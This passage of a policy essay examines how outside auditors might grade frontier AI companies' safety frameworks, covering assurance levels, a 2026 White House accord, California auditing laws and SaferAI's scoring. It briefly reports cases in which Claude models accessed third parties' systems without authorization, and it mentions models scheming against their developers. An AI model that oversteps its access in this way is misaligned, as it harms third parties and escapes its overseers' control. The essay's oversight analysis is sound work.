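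Homewood and colleagues also consider internal compliance reviews, which helps answer a question the rubric leaves open. Internal reviewers may understand the company better, and if they go first, they can find and fix problems before the company starts paying outside reviewers. But they lack an outsider's independence, so Homewood and colleagues treat internal reviews as a complement to third-party ones.

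### How sure are the auditors?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that are broader than a compliance review. Markus Anderljung, another of the rubric's authors, is one of several dozen co-authors, though the paper carries a notice that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as third parties rigorously verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

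The relevant standards are the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. An audit against the company's own policies is close to a compliance review. An audit against best practice goes further, but it still isn't the same as the rubric's test of credibility.

The audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would look at the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The access auditors need depends on the audit's scope and on how much confidence they want to offer. It can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records, and staff interviews. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system might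 summarize it for them.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company provides, and their conclusions mostly cover only a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The authors recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as anything within a year of the state of the art. They want the most advanced developers to aim for AAL-2 soon.

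The rubric has no equivalent of these assurance levels, so a C from auditors who spent three months interviewing staff looks the same as a C from auditors who read six documents. Publishing an assurance level next to the grades would show the difference and remind readers that, for now, even auditors with good access can be deceived.

Grades can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically once an assumption no longer holds. For a rubric audit, obvious triggers would be a new version of the framework or the departure of the people responsible for implementing it.

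The paper goes further on independence than Homewood and colleagues do. Its recommendations include mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. The authors also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that assess AI systems, so they have a professional interest in a market for audits. That interest is less of a concern because the recommendations on independence would constrain such organizations too.

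### The auditors under the White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

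The accord has four layers. Companies set up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls cover a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they aren't supposed to reach. The last item followed a series of incidents at the signatories, including four cases Anthropic had reported in which its Claude models accessed third parties' systems without authorization.

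Under the accord quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is much closer to a compliance review than to an adequacy review. If a company intends its controls to catch only the crudest attempts to misuse a model, and they do, the auditor can report that they are operating as intended. The accord as reported doesn't require anyone to judge whether the company's safety framework would keep risks acceptable.

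At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement lists SpaceX where the accord had xAI. The companies also committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance with the accord by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

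So an auditor could start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. Even then, the word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, which might eventually let auditors hold every company to the same standard, although the companies being audited would have written it.

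Each company picks its own auditor. The accord's wording, "auditor or evaluator", would allow either an accounting firm or an evaluation firm, and the reported terms contain none of the safeguards on independence that Brundage and colleagues recommend. They don't require publication either. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the companies have agreed to announce only their plan and timetable for the controls, by 31 December. The accord therefore requires even less disclosure than the minimalist design of Homewood and colleagues, in which the company at least confirms that a review took place. But it requires more follow-up, because the board committee must make sure the company fixes the problems the auditor finds.

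A signatory could go further and ask the same auditor to grade its safety framework on the rubric's seven criteria, then publish the grades. The auditor would already have much of the access it needs, so the extra cost should be modest compared with that of a separate audit. An accounting firm would, however, need outside help grading the credibility and robustness criteria.

### Verification in California

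In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how third-party organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The registry could make it harder for a company to hire a friendly but unqualified auditor. It doesn't settle how an auditor should judge a framework that is lawful but weak.

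*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, supports this general direction. Singer and colleagues argue that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They reason that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write detailed rules with confidence, but that waiting could leave the public exposed, so they prefer to trust companies' own safeguards and check the evidence.

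The report also describes the level of detail in companies' frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. If the state accepts general statements, even independent auditors with extensive access will face the vague commitments that Homewood and colleagues describe.

A new California bill, the Assure Act, would address the dependence on companies' goodwill. It would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. A legal mandate would make it harder for a company to turn auditors away, but the auditors would still need candid answers from its staff.

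## Reading the grades: stated limitations and how to combine scores

Alaga and colleagues list six limitations of their rubric. It offers no guidance on how to improve a framework, its criteria are hard to measure, and few people have the expertise to apply them. The criteria may be incomplete, the middle grades are hard to tell apart, and the criteria have no weights. Surveys, Delphi studies and audits each ease some of these problems, though an audit can make disagreement between graders harder to see.

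### How the limitations would show in the grades

The easiest limitation to notice is the lack of guidance. A company that gets a D for robustness can't tell from the grade whether to widen its safety margins or test its safeguards harder. Survey comments help, although 22 experts may each suggest a different fix. A Delphi panel can discuss those suggestions and identify which would raise the grade. Auditors can give the most specific advice because they can trace a weakness to a particular procedure or budget, but if the same auditors return a year later, they will be grading their own advice.

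Graders give the same text different grades when criteria are hard to measure, and credibility is probably the worst case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safety frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Two graders can therefore agree on every fact about a company's safeguards and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A survey shows how much graders disagree, and a Delphi study can show why. An audit replaces some guesses with facts, such as how many people work on security, but it can't supply a missing threshold. It also tends to produce grades from only one team, so readers can't see whether a second team would have graded differently.

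When experts are scarce, some questions go unanswered and graders guess at others. A grader who can't judge a biosecurity plan may grade it on the company's general reputation, and one warning sign is a grade sheet with the same letter for all seven criteria. An organizer could ask graders how confident they are in each grade, then report the results with and without the grades they were least sure of. A Delphi study takes more of the experts' time than a survey, but a biosecurity specialist can explain the plan to the others in the workshop. A small team can carry out an audit if it has the right mix of skills.

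The grades don't show whether the list of criteria is incomplete. For example, none of the rubric's 21 indicators deals specifically with how a company searches for kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet. A careful grader might raise this under robustness, but another might not. The omission matters because Stelling and colleagues found that nine of twelve frameworks contain no commitment to look for unknown risks, and the other three barely mention it. OpenAI once had such a commitment and later removed it. A survey organizer can ask what the criteria leave out, and a Delphi study can share one expert's answer with the whole panel. Auditors may find omissions that outsiders would miss, but their contract has to let them report on matters outside the seven criteria.

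The middle grades are hard to tell apart because the difference between a C and a D is largely the difference between "notable" and "major" room for improvement. In the invented survey of 22 experts, this alone could explain why eight chose a C and seven a D, so we can't tell from the count whether they disagreed about the framework or about what the letters mean. Giving survey respondents sample passages with agreed grades would help, and a Delphi panel can settle the meaning of the letters before it grades again. An audit team may use the letters consistently, but if every company hires a different team, a C at one company may be equivalent to a D at another.

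### Turning seven grades into one

The lack of weights matters when someone combines the grades. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, but a journalist who wants to rank twelve companies will probably calculate one anyway. In an example from the paper, a framework gets an F on both effectiveness criteria, credibility and robustness, and an A on the other five. If an A is worth 5 points and an F 0, the average is 25/7, or 3.57, which rounds to a B. The framework gets the second-best grade because the company would follow it faithfully and has explained it well, even though following it wouldn't keep risks acceptable.

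A plain average also gives the categories unequal weights that nobody chose. Adherence has three of the seven criteria, so it counts for 43% of the result, compared with 29% each for effectiveness and assurance. Averaging within each category first, and then across the three categories, gives the same framework 3.33, which rounds to a C.

Multiplying the three category scores is stricter, because a zero in any category makes the whole product zero. Here are four invented frameworks under each rule:

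| Grades | Average of criteria | Average of categories | Product of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| F on credibility and robustness, A on the rest | 3.57 | 3.33 | 0 |
| F on credibility only, A on the rest | 4.29 | 4.17 | 62.5 |
| B on everything | 4.00 | 4.00 | 64 |
| C on everything | 3.00 | 3.00 | 27 |

Multiplying the scores gives a zero to the authors' example but not to the framework in the second row. Graders think that framework has no credible way of keeping risks acceptable, but an A for robustness raises its effectiveness score to 2.5, so its product is almost the same as that of a framework with straight Bs. The zero also depends on how the organizer numbers the letters. If an A were worth 6 and an F worth 1, the framework in the first row would score 1 × 6 × 6 = 36, and one with straight Ds would score only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

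In a footnote, Alaga and colleagues mention a formula that combines multiplication with weights. They offer it only as a possibility, and they don't test it. The formula is:

(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, weighting each score before multiplying is the same as multiplying the three scores together and then multiplying the result by all three weights. Every framework's score changes by the same factor, so the ranking can't change. If one framework scores 4 on effectiveness, 2 on adherence and 2 on assurance, and another scores 2, 4 and 3, their products are 16 and 24. An organizer who cares most about effectiveness might give it a weight of 3 and leave the others at 1, but the scores would then be 48 and 72, and the less effective framework would still be ahead by the same proportion.

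Weights do work in a product if the organizer uses them as exponents. Squaring effectiveness gives

4² × 2 × 2 = 64

2² × 4 × 3 = 48

and the order reverses. The two frameworks tie when the exponent is about 1.58, so anyone who thinks effectiveness deserves a higher exponent than that should prefer the first. An organizer who publishes a ranking could publish such tipping points with it, which would let readers apply their own view of what matters.

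Someone still has to choose the exponents. Survey participants could each propose weights, ideally before they see any grades, so that nobody can pick weights to favor a particular company. A Delphi panel could then discuss the proposals. An audit doesn't help here, because knowing more about one company has no bearing on how much transparency should count relative to credibility. A simpler rule would cap the overall grade at the credibility grade, which would give the top two frameworks in the table an F.

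### SaferAI's checklist

In a study first posted for SaferAI in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues note that the rubric had been proposed but not applied. Nobody appears to have published grades for a real company's framework under it yet. Their own study used 65 narrow criteria instead of the rubric's seven broad ones.

The criteria fall under four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Every criterion has its own weight and a checklist of what a good framework should contain. Each score must be one of seven values from 0% to 100%. The gaps between values are widest in the middle of the scale (25%, 50% and 75%), because the researchers think distinctions there are inherently coarse. One researcher scored the first three dimensions for all twelve companies, and a second scored governance. Two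 others then reviewed the scores and the reasons for them.

Total scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. This suggests companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, although clauses taken from twelve documents wouldn't necessarily work together. Copying would help more in governance, where the best existing practices add up to 75% and the median is 20%, than in risk analysis and evaluation, where the figures are 39% and 17%. The researchers suggest that AI companies could borrow risk committees and internal audit from banking and nuclear power, whereas good ways of measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

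This level of detail largely makes up for the rubric's lack of guidance. OpenAI, for instance, can see that its framework describes security measures in detail for models with "High" capability but not for those with "Critical" capability, the next level up. Narrow criteria also reveal small changes. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils involved in governance, and version 3 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Version 2 also cited a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, and version 3 dropped the number. A panel that gave version 2 a C for transparency might well have given version 3 the same grade, which would not have shown these changes.

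But the scores measure whether a commitment is present and how detailed it is, not whether it is good. Naver, the South Korean internet company, scored 90% for evaluation frequency because it promised to test its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. The score doesn't show whether a sixfold rise is far too much to leave untested. Under the rubric, an expert would judge that as a question of credibility. A company can also earn points for promises it doesn't keep. According to the first version of the study, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a published summary of a model's properties and test results), despite having committed to share evaluation results. Checking for this requires a compliance review, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessments of compliance as limited so far, partly because there are no standardized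 external audits.

Two facts about individual companies affect how to read the results. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the first version. The top-scoring document is version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026.

### Would other scorers agree?

Stelling and colleagues say they revised the scores until disagreements were minimal, but they report no measure of agreement between scorers. Such a measure would be hard to calculate because only one person scored each criterion from scratch. Reviewers who start from a colleague's score and explanation are likely to end up closer to that score than they would have on their own.

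The study's two versions offer a rough substitute. From the first to the second, xAI's score for how clearly it assigns responsibility for each risk fell from 75% to 25%. Google DeepMind's score for sharing information with governments and other companies rose from 10% to 50%, apparently for the same document. The totals hardly changed, with the highest going from 35% to 34% and the median from 18.5% to 18%, presumably because changes in opposite directions canceled out. The scores on single criteria, which a company would use to decide what to fix, therefore look less stable than the totals.

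Close rankings are also fragile. In the current version, Meta is just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. Doubling the weight of risk treatment, the dimension that covers safeguards and monitoring, would put Google DeepMind ahead, 21.8% to 21.0%. In the first version, Meta led by a little over two points, and nearly all of that lead came from one criterion, the policy on halting development when safeguards fall short. Meta scored 75% on it and Google DeepMind scored 10%. Because the criterion has a weight of 3.25%, this difference added 2.1 points to Meta's lead. Anyone who doubts that Meta would halt development has good reason to ignore that lead.

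A scorecard that grades conduct gives very different results. On AI Lab Watch (2025), a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind scored 21% in July 2025 and Meta scored 5%. The site has seven weighted categories, including work to prevent misuse and preparations for models that scheme against their developers. Two categories, risk assessment and support for safety research, account for about 70% of the gap between the companies. In risk assessment, which covers testing models for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1%. For safety research, the scores were 56% and 28%. A company can write a reasonably thorough framework without doing much testing or supporting much safety research.

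However, differences in what the projects grade only partly explain why their results differ. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ in the safety-frameworks domain. That domain follows SaferAI's four headings, so the panel was grading much the same thing, yet it ranked the two companies in the opposite order from SaferAI. By the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the gap had narrowed to a C and a C-. A single strong promise may count for less in an expert's overall judgment than on a checklist. Experts may also be influenced by what they know of the companies' wider records, which is the reputation problem discussed earlier.

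Stein-Perlman's scorecard site describes its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls", and he endorses its words more than its numbers. When he announced the scorecard, one reader asked why it had so many numbers if he wasn't happy with them, and another asked what a score of 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, replied to the first that the numbers were much better than nothing and that he knew of no better design. A designer of the site added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts, usually where the companies' scores differ most. The rubric's grades could be useful in the same way, as long as the graders' reasons are published with them.
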